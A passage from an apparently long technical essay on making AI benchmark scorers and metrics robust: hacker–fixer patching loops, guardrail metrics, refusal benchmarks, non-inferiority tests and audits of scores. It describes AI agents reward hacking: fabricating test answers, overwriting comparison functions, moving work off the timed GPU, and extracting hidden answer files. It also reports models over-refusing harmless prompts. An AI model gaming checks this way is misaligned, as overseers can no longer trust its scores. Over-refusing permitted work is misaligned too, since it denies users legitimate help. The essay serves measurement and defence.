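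In round 11, one fixer happened to test its patch on an ordinary solution, saw the solution fail, and narrowed the block. The benign pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 94 percent. Over the next two rounds, patches from other tasks restored the broad block, and the rate fell to zero again.

After the loop, Zhong and colleagues showed a fixer honest solutions that the scorer had rejected and asked it to relax the checks responsible. This restored the benign pass rate to 98 percent for Gemini, and the attack success rate at the end of the loop stayed at zero. At round 5, however, the uncorrected scorer had stopped every unhinted attack by Gemini mostly by rejecting everything, and the relaxed scorer let 61 percent of them through.

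An overly strict scorer can also distort comparisons between models. In round 11, the scorer accepted 94 percent of Gemini's honest attempts but only 22 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's. The original scorer had accepted 98 and 90 percent, respectively. Opus preferred a different way of calling Nvidia's mathematics library, which one of the patches had accidentally broken. Anyone comparing the round 11 scores would have concluded that Gemini was far better at writing these programs.

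A language-model solver checked every patch on Terminal-Bench, yet the benign pass rate fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. One successful attempt shows only that a patched task accepts one solution, and honest agents use many. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for instance, the fixer added a test that compared the program's internal calculations with a reference. The test caught agents that faked the result, but it also rejected honest solutions that improved the model in a different way.

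Whether the Terminal-Bench repair was worth this cost depends on how often agents attack. Suppose a share *a* of all attempts are attacks that succeed at the unhinted rates. The patches remove 22.5 percentage points of false passes from those attempts and 10.9 points of honest passes from the rest. They remove more false passes than honest ones only if

22.5*a* > 10.9(1 − *a*)

which means that *a* has to be above about 33 percent. In the evaluation logs that CAISI searched, the highest rate of successful cheating of any one kind was 4.8 percent. If 5 percent of attempts were attacks, the patches would remove about 1.1 points of false score and 10.4 points of honest score. Someone who only wants an accurate average would be better off with the original scorer and a review of the logs.

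*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found that lenient scorers do more damage in training than strict ones. Rejecting honest work still does harm, because the model learns to avoid good solutions that the scorer doesn't recognise.

### An isolated scorer and three checks on every patch

In a successor published in October 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues make two main changes to the loop. They isolate the scorer before the first attack and check each patch more thoroughly.

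To isolate the scorer, the experimenters run the reference solution in a throwaway container and record which files it changes. This gives a list of outputs to copy into a fresh container, where the scorer runs. The list starts broad, usually including the agent's whole working directory, and the fixer can shorten it later. When the experimenters prevented the fixer from changing the list, attackers who could read the scoring code succeeded in 86.6 percent of attempts, compared with 63.1 percent under the full method.

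Every patch then has to pass three gates:

1. *Review.* A model compares the task before and after the patch. It rejects patches that remove real checks or change what counts as finishing the task.
2. *Replay.* Every honest solution saved so far has to pass.
3. *A fresh attempt.* A solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the scoring code has to solve the task. Its solution joins the saved ones if it can be replayed.

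One task was to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer shortened the list of outputs, and all 11 saved solutions still passed. The fresh solver then wrote a program that depended on a file missing from the new list, so the program failed and the gate rejected the patch. On the next try, the fixer added the file to the list and kept the rest of its changes.

Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit. Stronger models then made three attempts at each task under each condition. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

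| Version of the benchmark | Honest work | Attack without hints | Documented exploits | Attack with the scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Isolated scorer, no patches | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Isolated scorer, one repair | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Isolated scorer, up to 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Up to 15 rounds, no isolation | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
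| Isolated scorer, up to 15 rounds, no gates | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

Isolation alone stopped most of the documented exploits and did not lower the benign pass rate. Fifteen rounds of patching without isolation left 82 percent of those exploits working. This is good evidence for removing the opportunity to exploit the metric before trying other repairs.

The gates prevented most of the over-restriction. Without them, the benign pass rate fell by 20 points, while resistance to attack improved slightly. The benefit of each individual gate is less clear. Leaving out replay lowered the benign pass rate to 87.6 percent, but leaving out the fresh attempt or the review gave rates of 91.5 and 93.5 percent respectively, no worse than the full method's. The review may still be useful for catching patches that make a task easier, since those would not lower the benign pass rate.

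For the one-off repair, the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on the unpatched scorer, and the fixer addressed them all in one patch. Repeated rounds did better because each patch exposed a new weakness. On one task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker first submitted its own tests in place of the real ones. After a repair, it disabled the function that the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the hacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, the hacker fabricated answers for the test cases, skipped tests or made the program exit early. The one-off repair had left the original comparison function in place, and Opus 5 beat that scorer in all three attempts, but it failed in all three against the final version from the repeated rounds.

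The repeated loop also cost more, about $1.45 per task in model use compared with $0.24, so part of its advantage may come from the larger budget. Most of the gain against attackers without the code came early. Their success rate had dropped to 13.1 percent by round 5, and the next ten rounds lowered it by only one percentage point.

An attacker who could read the scoring code still succeeded in 63.1 percent of attempts. On KernelBench, the same method reduced Opus 5's success rate to zero without access to the code, but the rate was 81.1 percent with access. The test attackers in the June experiment never saw the code either, so its zeros may not hold against attackers who can read it, as they can on any benchmark with a public scorer.

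The loop can also stop before a task is robust, because it ends when its own hacker finds no more exploits. This happened on a KernelBench task that required calculating averages. Opus 5 later found that it could move the calculation from the GPU to the CPU. The scorer timed only the GPU, so the program appeared extremely fast.

### Why the audits disagree

The two hacker–fixer papers and the dataset paper appear to describe the same set of attacks, but they report different numbers of exploitable tasks.

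| Audit | Tasks examined | Exploitable | Exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 47 of 89 |

The difference in the number of tasks examined is easy to explain. The benchmarks overlap, and the total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice.

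The increase from 13 to 47 is harder to explain, and Zeng and colleagues give no reason for it. They used the same three attacking models as the June paper and report the same 3,632 successful exploits. The count for SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, is 238 in both papers, so the whole increase comes from the other four. The team seems more likely to have changed how it assigned exploits to tasks than to have run new attacks. Until someone explains the change, the share of exploitable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 could reasonably be put anywhere from 15 to 53 percent.

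Any such count also depends on how hard the attackers try. The later experiment used 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the June audit had found exploits for 28 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro made three new attempts at each task, without hints, and found exploits for 36. Pooling the attempts from three runs of the experiment, up to nine per task, raised the number to 51. An audit that reports how many tasks are exploitable should therefore also report the number of attempts per task.

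### What zero successes can show

None of Gemini's 49 unhinted attacks on the finished KernelBench scorer succeeded. This doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 49 fail is (1 − *p*)⁴⁹. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/49) ≈ 0.059

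After 49 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, provided they all fail. If the true rate were 1 percent, 49 attacks would all fail 61 percent of the time, and a training run with 10,000 such attempts would still include about a hundred successes. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

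The bound applies only to that attacker, on that task, with the same prompt and information. For example, the 49 attempts that missed the exploit that slowed down the reference program give the same 6 percent bound, but attackers who could read the code found it. The bound also doesn't cover a model in training, which receives a reward after each attempt and can build on a partial success.

Related attempts provide less evidence than independent ones. The 133 attacks with documented exploits also failed against the finished scorer. If they were independent, the bound would be 2.2 percent, but they were based on only 15 exploits. If all the attempts at one exploit tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 15 independent attempts, and the bound is about 18 percent.

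A few failed attempts per task are especially weak evidence that a repair worked. Opus 5 had exploited 295 tasks across three benchmarks before Zeng and colleagues repaired them. After the repairs, it failed to exploit 201 of those tasks in three unhinted attempts at each. If an exploit works 30 percent of the time, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time, so some of the 201 tasks are probably still exploitable.

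### Tasks that no scorer patch can fix

One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to delete a file securely by overwriting its contents several times before removing it. Inside the container, secure and ordinary deletion look the same because the file is gone either way. They differ on the underlying disk, which the scorer cannot read. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a task needs a different evaluation set-up.

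The designer can give the scorer access to the missing evidence, for example by running the task on a virtual disk that the scorer can inspect afterwards. They can also narrow the claim, so that a pass means only that the agent removed the file, or they can drop the task. Checking the agent's history for the secure-deletion command would be a poor substitute, since an agent can run the command on another file, and an honest agent might overwrite the file in some other way.

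Sometimes the task can be changed to remove the shortcut. In one task, the agent had to monitor network traffic to find out which addresses a program was contacting. It read the addresses in the program's source code instead. Its report was correct, so checking the report could not reveal how it had found them. If the program generated new addresses each time it ran, the source code would no longer contain the answer.

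Published solutions create a similar problem, because a copied answer can be identical to an original one. The Terminal-Bench team says it dropped two tasks from version 4.0 for this reason.

### Versioning the metric and rescoring old results

Scores from before and after a metric is repaired are not comparable. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Many of the faults had penalised honest work. For instance, one task asked for a query written for the database PostgreSQL, but its tests expected a different system, Spark SQL. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored 12.1 percentage points higher because of the fixes, although the model had not changed. Someone who compared its new score with another model's old one could have mistaken the gain for an advance in the model.

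The systems' ranking changed much less than their scores. *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958. A repair that blocks exploits could change the ranking more, because only some systems use them.

The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions by how much work a change requires from people who use the scores:

- *Rerun.* If the tasks, prompts, tools or time limits change, the first number goes up and every agent has to be run again.
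- *Regrade.* If only the scorer changes, the second number goes up, and saved work can be scored again.
- *Reuse.* If the change affects only documentation or other details that cannot alter a score, the third number goes up and old results still count.

Regrading old runs takes much less compute than rerunning the agents, but it works only if the saved records contain everything the new scorer uses. If the shop adds a check on refund amounts, it can regrade old runs because the saved databases include the amounts. An agent that scored 75 but entered the wrong amount in 7 of the cases it passed would now score 68. The shop should regrade the trivial agents too, since the score of the script that entered a refund of zero for every request falls from 60 to 0. If the shop also wants to score the replies but didn't save them, it has to run every agent again.

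Rescoring old behaviour is also valid only if the agent would have done the same thing under the new scorer. Zhong and colleagues relied on this when they generated their attacks on KernelBench once and scored the same programs against each version of the patches. The attackers had never seen the scoring code or received a verdict, so changing the scorer could not have changed what they wrote. Attackers who can read the code would adapt to each patch, so they have to generate new attacks for every version.

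Regrading the saved outputs of a model trained on the old metric shows how much of its score came from the flaw. It can't show what the model would have learned from the repaired metric, because the model may have learned to rely on the flaw. Finding that out requires retraining the model from a point before it learned the exploit.

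## Surrounding a metric with guardrail metrics

Repairing a metric rarely removes every degenerate behaviour, so its users often track other metrics alongside it. A *guardrail metric* is a second metric that must not get worse by more than a stated margin, whatever the main metric does. It doesn't have to measure success, but it should get worse when the main metric rises for the wrong reason.

The practice is most developed in online experiments, also called A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, sort the metrics in Microsoft's experiments by their role:

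- *Data-quality metrics* show whether the experiment ran correctly. One compares the sizes of the two groups with the intended ratio, because a mismatch usually makes the results worthless.
- The *overall evaluation criterion* is the metric, or small set of metrics, that decides whether the new version succeeded. It has to respond within a short experiment and also indicate long-term value.
- *Guardrail metrics* include the time a page takes to load. A new feature usually slows the page slightly, which is acceptable, but a large slowdown is not.
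- *Diagnostic metrics*, such as the click rate on one part of a page, help explain why the overall criterion changed.

Most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a few to make the decision. They check data quality first. In an evaluation of an AI agent, the share of runs that crashed would be a data-quality metric, and the cost per task could be a guardrail.

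### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Users who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had set share of all web searches and revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that looked only at short-term queries and revenue would have kept the bug.

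To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users cannot show which version is better, because the experiment's design fixes how many are in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because more queries may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they gave up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, since satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key part of its overall criterion, and Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising revenue only when engagement measures such as this one don't suffer.

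Suppose a user normally makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, and a bug changes this to 9.5 visits with 2.4 queries each. Monthly queries per user rise 14 percent, from 20 to 22.8, although people come back less often.

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) tested Bing's metrics on past experiments that experts had labelled as good or bad for users, using user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. Of the common metrics compared, sessions per user agreed with the labels least often. As far as the paper reports, it rarely pointed the wrong way, but few changes to a search engine alter people's habits enough to show up in a short experiment. Queries per user agreed with the labels better when a decrease counted as an improvement, the opposite of how the executives' goal would have treated it.

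A guardrail therefore has to move in the right direction when harm occurs, and quickly enough for someone to notice. Small changes to its definition can help. One Bing metric measured the time until a user's first click on a result. When Dmitriev and Wu counted only clicks where the user did not return for at least 30 seconds, the metric's agreement with the labels tripled.

### Choosing a guardrail for each remaining behaviour

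Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent on real customers, and its main metric is the share of requests the agent closes without help from staff. Several behaviours from the catalogue would raise this share, and each suggests a guardrail.

| Behaviour that closes more requests | Measure that it would worsen |
|---|---|
| Close the request without answering | Customers who write again within seven days |
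| Grant every refund | Refunds that break the policy, in a random sample that staff check |
| Refuse every refund | Valid requests refused, in the same sample |
| Keep asking for documents until the customer gives up | Valid requests still unpaid after two weeks |

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the degenerate behaviours that still raise the main metric after its repair.
2. For each one, choose a measure that it would worsen, preferably one that uses different data from the main metric.
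3. Run the behaviour, in a simulation if it could harm customers, and check that the guardrail detects it.
4. Run a version known to be better, and check that it passes.
5. Set the margin before comparing any new versions.

The third and fourth steps test a guardrail the way the labelled experiments tested Bing's metrics. A team without a history of labelled experiments can use its trivial agents as the known bad versions. For example, if a guardrail doesn't move when an agent refuses every request, it won't protect against an agent that refuses too many.

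### Truthful answers that say nothing

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful, as they point out, so the benchmark needed a second measure from the start.

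They also scored whether each answer was informative. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) used the same benchmark, and its rater instructions describe "7 years of bad luck" as an informative but untruthful answer to the mirror question, and "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative.

The table gives percentages of answers. GPT-3, the largest model in the main tests, appears with its default prompt and with a prompt that encourages truthful answers.

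| Who answered | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20 | 98 | 18 to 20 |
| GPT-3, prompt that encourages truth | 58 | 63 | 21 |
| A person with internet access | 94 | 93 | 87 |

The second prompt made GPT-3 truthful almost three times as often. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative hardly changed, so most of the gain came from answers that told the reader nothing useful. A UnifiedQA model with only 60 million parameters was truthful as often as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the better prompt, but the UnifiedQA models were the least informative in the study.

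These results show why it matters to score both properties on the same answer, since two separate averages would hide how often they occur together. If truth and informativeness were unrelated, rates of 58 and 63 percent would give about 37 percent of answers with both. The actual figure was 21 percent, because the truthful answers were often uninformative.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

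A model can earn full marks on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. Such a benchmark also needs a guardrail, namely the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, ideally ones that closely resemble the harmful ones.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design in May 2026. The prompts come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. One protein is benign, one is borderline, and one is *dual-use*, meaning that the work has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm. Each model tried every prompt five times. To combine the two error rates, Weidener and colleagues use a statistic called Youden's J:

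J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything (1 − 1) or nothing (0 − 0). It can score above zero only if it refuses the two kinds of prompt at different rates.

A separate set of 15 prompts asked for openly harmful work. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused in all 75 attempts, so a safety score based on these prompts would rank the two models equally. But Kimi also refused about 95 percent of the 141 research prompts. A third of those were benign, so Kimi must have refused at least 84 percent of the benign ones, and its J cannot be higher than about 0.16. Grok had the highest J of any model, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. DeepSeek V3.2 refused under 1 percent of the research prompts and only one of the 75 attempts at openly harmful work.

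One version of a model can also refuse more often than another yet be worse at telling which requests it should refuse. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dual-use requests.

J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, so it does not establish which model is safest. The prompts describe plausible research, and a laboratory with a good reason to study a toxin would consider some of the refusals errors. The prompts also cover only one field. A different benchmark of the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), tests models that answer questions from documents. It also reports both false refusals and missed refusals, where the model should have declined to answer but didn't.

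### Testing that nothing got worse

Suppose a developer will release a new model only if it doesn't refuse many more harmless requests than the old one. The developer tests both models on separate random samples of harmless prompts and finds no statistically significant increase in refusals. This is weak evidence that refusals didn't increase, because a small test can miss a large change.

A *non-inferiority test* starts from the opposite assumption. It assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the new version has to provide the evidence against this. It passes if

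observed worsening + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The standard error measures how much the observed difference would vary by chance. With the factor 1.645, a version worse by exactly the margin passes about 5 percent of the time.

Here are two invented trials with a margin of 2 percentage points.

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts per model | 500 | 5,000 |
| Refused by the old model | 20 (4.0%) | 200 (4.0%) |
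| Refused by the new model | 28 (5.6%) | 245 (4.9%) |
| Observed worsening | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Upper limit on the worsening | 3.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Significantly worse? | No | Yes |
| Passes the non-inferiority test? | No | Yes |

The usual test leads the developer to the wrong decision in both cases. In the small trial, it detects no increase in needless refusals, although they might have nearly doubled. In the large trial, it detects a real increase, but one that is almost certainly smaller than the maximum the developer was willing to accept.

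Spotify uses both kinds of test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a rule that requires every guardrail to pass a non-inferiority test and also blocks a release if any monitored metric has significantly deteriorated. The new model in the large trial would fail under this rule. Schultzberg and colleagues include the deterioration test partly because people sometimes set margins that are too wide. They also use it alone for some metrics because it needs no margin, though they acknowledge that a non-significant result is not evidence that the metric held steady.

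No statistical method can choose the margin. In this example, a margin of 2 points allows needless refusals to rise by half, from 4 to 6 percent, and the developer has to decide whether the improvement elsewhere is worth that. Increases within the margin can also add up. If five releases each add 1.5 points, each could pass when compared with the previous release, but the refusal rate would rise from 4 to 11.5 percent. It is safer to compare every release with a fixed reference version as well.

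### When several guardrails must all pass

Adding guardrails makes it harder for a bad version to get through, but also for a good one. A test's *power* is the chance that it reaches the right positive verdict, which for a guardrail means passing a harmless change. Experimenters commonly aim for 80 percent. If a change is harmless and five independent guardrails each have 80 percent power, the chance that all five pass is

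0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of harmless changes would therefore fail. With ten guardrails, only 11 percent would pass.

People who run several tests often correct for this by making each test stricter, so that a false positive does not slip through by luck. Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails don't need that correction. A harmful change has to pass every guardrail, so extra guardrails never give it another chance to succeed. The error that multiplies is rejecting a good change, and the remedy is to give each test more power. If the team accepts a probability β of wrongly rejecting a good change, and there are G guardrails and at least one success metric, each test needs a power of

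1 − β / (G + 1)

For β = 0.2 and five guardrails, this is 96.7 percent. Each guardrail then wrongly fails at most 3.3 percent of the time, as does the test of success, so the six errors add up to at most 20 percent. (If there are several success metrics and any one of them can justify a release, those tests do have to be stricter, because each gives a useless change another chance.)

More power requires more data. In the refusal example, if both models truly refuse 4 percent of harmless prompts, reaching 80 percent power takes about 1,200 prompts per model, and reaching 96.7 percent power takes about 2,300.

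Schultzberg and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with five success metrics, five guardrails and a few other checks, all independent of one another. Their full rule approved a real improvement 25.5 percent of the time without the correction and 85.9 percent of the time with it. The problem is smaller when guardrails tend to move together. When the guardrails were almost perfectly correlated in the simulation, all five passed 76.6 percent of the time even without the correction.

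A team that cannot collect the extra data can drop a guardrail or widen a margin. Schultzberg and colleagues warn against leaving a metric out of the decision rule because it needs too large a sample, then considering it anyway. The metric still affects which changes get released, but nobody has calculated how often it leads to a mistake.

### Sums, products and thresholds

A team can combine the metrics into one number instead of keeping them separate. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recommend that teams ideally do this for the measures of success in an online experiment. Schultzberg and colleagues object that finding a good combination takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that people may struggle to understand the combined number.

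The formula can change which model wins. In this invented example, the threshold rule requires a model to refuse at least 90 percent of harmful requests, then ranks the models that qualify by how many harmless requests they answer.

| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless answered (%) | Average | Sum weighted 70:30 for safety | Product | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
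| Cautious | 98 | 70 | 84 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 70 |
| Balanced | 91 | 88 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 80.1 | 88 |
| Permissive | 84 | 99 | 91.5 | 88.5 | 83.2 | Fails |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0 | Fails |

The average and the product rank the permissive model first, while the other two rules rank the balanced one first. A weighted sum lets a gain on one metric offset a loss on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a model can make up for answering another 1 percent of the harmful requests by answering another 1 percent of the harmless ones. Giving safety more weight means the model must answer more harmless requests to make up the same loss, but it also raises to 70 the score of the model that refuses everything. Youden's J ranks models in the same order as the plain average, so it would also put the permissive model first.

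The product of the two metrics is zero for both trivial strategies, so it guards well against extreme behaviour. It is much less protective in the middle of the range, where a gain on one metric can still offset a loss on the other.

Only the threshold prevents such trades below the stated limit, but it makes small measurement errors important. If the balanced model truly refuses 91 percent of harmful requests, a test with 200 of them would put it below 90 percent about a quarter of the time. A threshold also gives no credit for exceeding the minimum, so a developer who optimises the remaining metric should expect the safety score to settle close to 90. The limit therefore has to be a level that people would accept in use. When two metrics apply to the same output, such as the truth and informativeness of an answer, the team should also require each output to satisfy both before computing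 any average.

### Guardrails inside training

A developer can include guardrails in the training objective. The simplest way is to add them to the reward with fixed weights, which has the same weakness as any weighted sum. *Constrained optimisation* keeps the limits explicit. It looks for the policy π that gives the highest main reward R₀, subject to a minimum cᵢ for each guardrail reward Rᵢ:

maximise R₀(π), subject to Rᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for every i

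A common way to solve this problem is *Lagrangian relaxation*, which turns each limit into a term with an adjustable weight λᵢ:

R₀(π) + Σ λᵢ (Rᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the policy to increase this total. The second raises λᵢ if the policy violates limit i, and lowers λᵢ, but never below zero, if the policy meets the limit with a margin.

Suppose a model has to answer at least 90 percent of harmless requests, and after each round the weight on this requirement rises by five times any shortfall or falls by five times any surplus. If the weight is 1 and the model answers 84 percent, the weight rises to 1 + 5 × 0.06 = 1.3, which puts more pressure on answering in the next round. If the model later answers 93 percent, the weight falls by 0.15. The developer chooses the 90 percent limit, which is easier to explain than a weight, and the algorithm searches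 for the weight that meets it.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to over-optimisation, the eventual fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had measured. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method that uses one reward model:

1. Train a model to get the highest score it can, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.
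2. Score the results with a separate "gold" model, and find the reward at which the gold score stops improving.
3. Train again with that reward as the target. Once the model reaches it, the objective is to stay close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

The second run raises the reward model's score only up to a target. In the invented best-of-n example, quality peaked at 147 responses, so the target would be the proxy score at that point.

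The method needs a trustworthy separate measure and an extra training run that deliberately over-optimizes the reward. It also assumes that a given reward corresponds to the same quality in both runs. A model could reach the target by writing better answers or by using an exploit, and the limit alone doesn't distinguish them. Staying close to the starting model should make an unusual exploit less likely, but not one that the starting model already uses. With several reward models, as in the original method, the safe level for one could depend on the levels of the others.

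### Guardrails are proxies too

A guardrail is also a metric, so a system can game it too. For example, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures needless refusals by checking whether a reply's opening is similar enough to one in a list of standard refusals. By this measure, Mistral-7B refused 1.33 percent of 913 harmless prompts and the paper's own model refused 1.86 percent. A reply that opens politely and then avoids the question would probably not count, so a model could keep its measured refusal rate low by being evasive.

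Evasive and partial answers are common enough to matter. Weidener and colleagues found that counting partial answers as refusals would raise the average refusal rate on benign prompts by 18 percentage points. They also found that a program that looks for refusal phrases agreed with a panel of three LLM judges on 97.3 percent of 150 prompts. In all four disagreements, the program missed a hedged refusal. An error rate of 2.7 percent is small when reading a score, but a model trained on the program's verdicts could learn to hedge.

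Guardrails can also raise false alarms. In one experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, links on the home page of the news site MSN opened in a new browser tab, and the page's measured average load time rose by 8.32 percent even though the page had not become slower. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to it, which removed many fast reloads from the average. The number of page loads had fallen by 7.8 percent, so Dmitriev and colleagues advise reporting the numerator and denominator of any such ratio separately.

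Guardrails are still useful despite this objection, because a system has to satisfy all of them at once, which is usually harder than gaming one metric. But an auditor has to test the whole set together. For the shop's trial, a breaker might propose an agent that tells every customer to expect a decision in three weeks and then closes the request. The main metric rises to 100 percent, nobody writes again within seven days, and the agent neither grants an invalid refund nor refuses a valid one. Only the count of valid requests still unpaid after two weeks reveals the problem. If the shop had left out that guardrail to save money, the agent would have passed every remaining check.

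To search automatically for behaviours that score well without doing the task, the auditor can reward an attacker only when it raises the main metric and passes every guardrail. If the attacker succeeds, people should read what it did and add or change a guardrail.

Developers can also keep some measures out of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to evaluate the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks rather than rely on a high reward-model score. For example, a developer might train on the program that detects refusal phrases and have people read a sample of replies without using their verdicts as a reward. If the program detects fewer refusals while the readers find more evasive answers, the model has probably learned to game the program.

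If a measure is held out of training, training does nothing to prevent the harm it detects. Guardrails that are hard to fake are better candidates for training than ones that depend on surface wording, but each important harm still needs at least one measure that training never uses.

A measure also stops being independent if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and the readers' score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. The developer can avoid this error by using one set of human judgements to choose the checkpoint and a new set to report its quality.

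## Checking scores once the metric is in use

An audit before release covers only the behaviours its attackers could find at the time, and stronger systems may find others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

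Longer use also gives a system more chances to find an exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answers in a hidden file. The models often played several games before they found the file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. A test of one game per model would have missed much of this behaviour.

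### Three checks on a score

1. *Read transcripts.* Read the highest-scoring runs, the unusual ones and a random sample of ordinary passes.
2. *Rerun the successes.* Score them again with tests that the system has never seen.
3. *Compare with an independent measure.* Check whether the score still moves with something that the benchmark doesn't compute.

Unusual runs include passes on tasks that similar systems always fail, and passes that took far fewer steps than normal. A random sample of passes is also necessary, because an exploit can look ordinary until someone reads the run. If 5 percent of passes are exploits, reading 20 random passes gives a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one exploit, and reading 60 gives a 95 percent chance.

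A language model can read every transcript first. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a developer of coding models, did this after finding that all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable. Agents could copy solutions from leaked project history or find them on the web. Poolside removed the history, ran an LLM judge over every evaluation run and added a manual review, which found no significant reward hacking. The judge looked for those particular strategies, so the result is weaker evidence about other strategies.

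The second check requires a stricter scorer that plays no part in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses one evaluator to reward its coding models and a stricter one only for auditing. If 80 solutions pass the first and 65 of those pass the second, someone has to read the other 15 to see which are exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared a secure scorer with an insecure one and found that many apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the insecure scorer had missed.

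Finding a copied answer still requires reading the transcript, because rerunning the tests won't detect it. The independent measure can reveal problems that both transcripts and reruns miss. If the refund agent's benchmark score rises from 75 to 90 while staff keep finding the same share of wrong refunds, the shop should audit the benchmark again.

### How often models look for shortcuts unprompted

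According to Roth and colleagues, METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had engaged in reward hacking, without being asked to, in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Newer models still look for shortcuts, although how often they do so depends heavily on the task and the opportunity.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, and ran each model three times per task. Gui had removed later versions of the code from the project history and blocked internet access, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, in the project history, in the storage underneath it or elsewhere on the disk. More models tended to look on harder tasks, and no model looked on two of the tasks.

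Gui recorded attempts, not successful exploits, and deciding what counts as an attempt takes judgement. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the installed packages on one task, but Gui regards this as ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a build system. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke reward hacking and tested no GPT models, so the results don't give a typical rate. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but Gui did not examine the models' training.

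### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Some benchmarks avoid this kind of judgement by making exploitation countable. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions:

1. Take a task with a written description and a set of tests.
2. Have a language model change the tests so that they contradict the description. It either alters one expected result, say from 2 to 3, or adds a second test that demands a different result for the same input.
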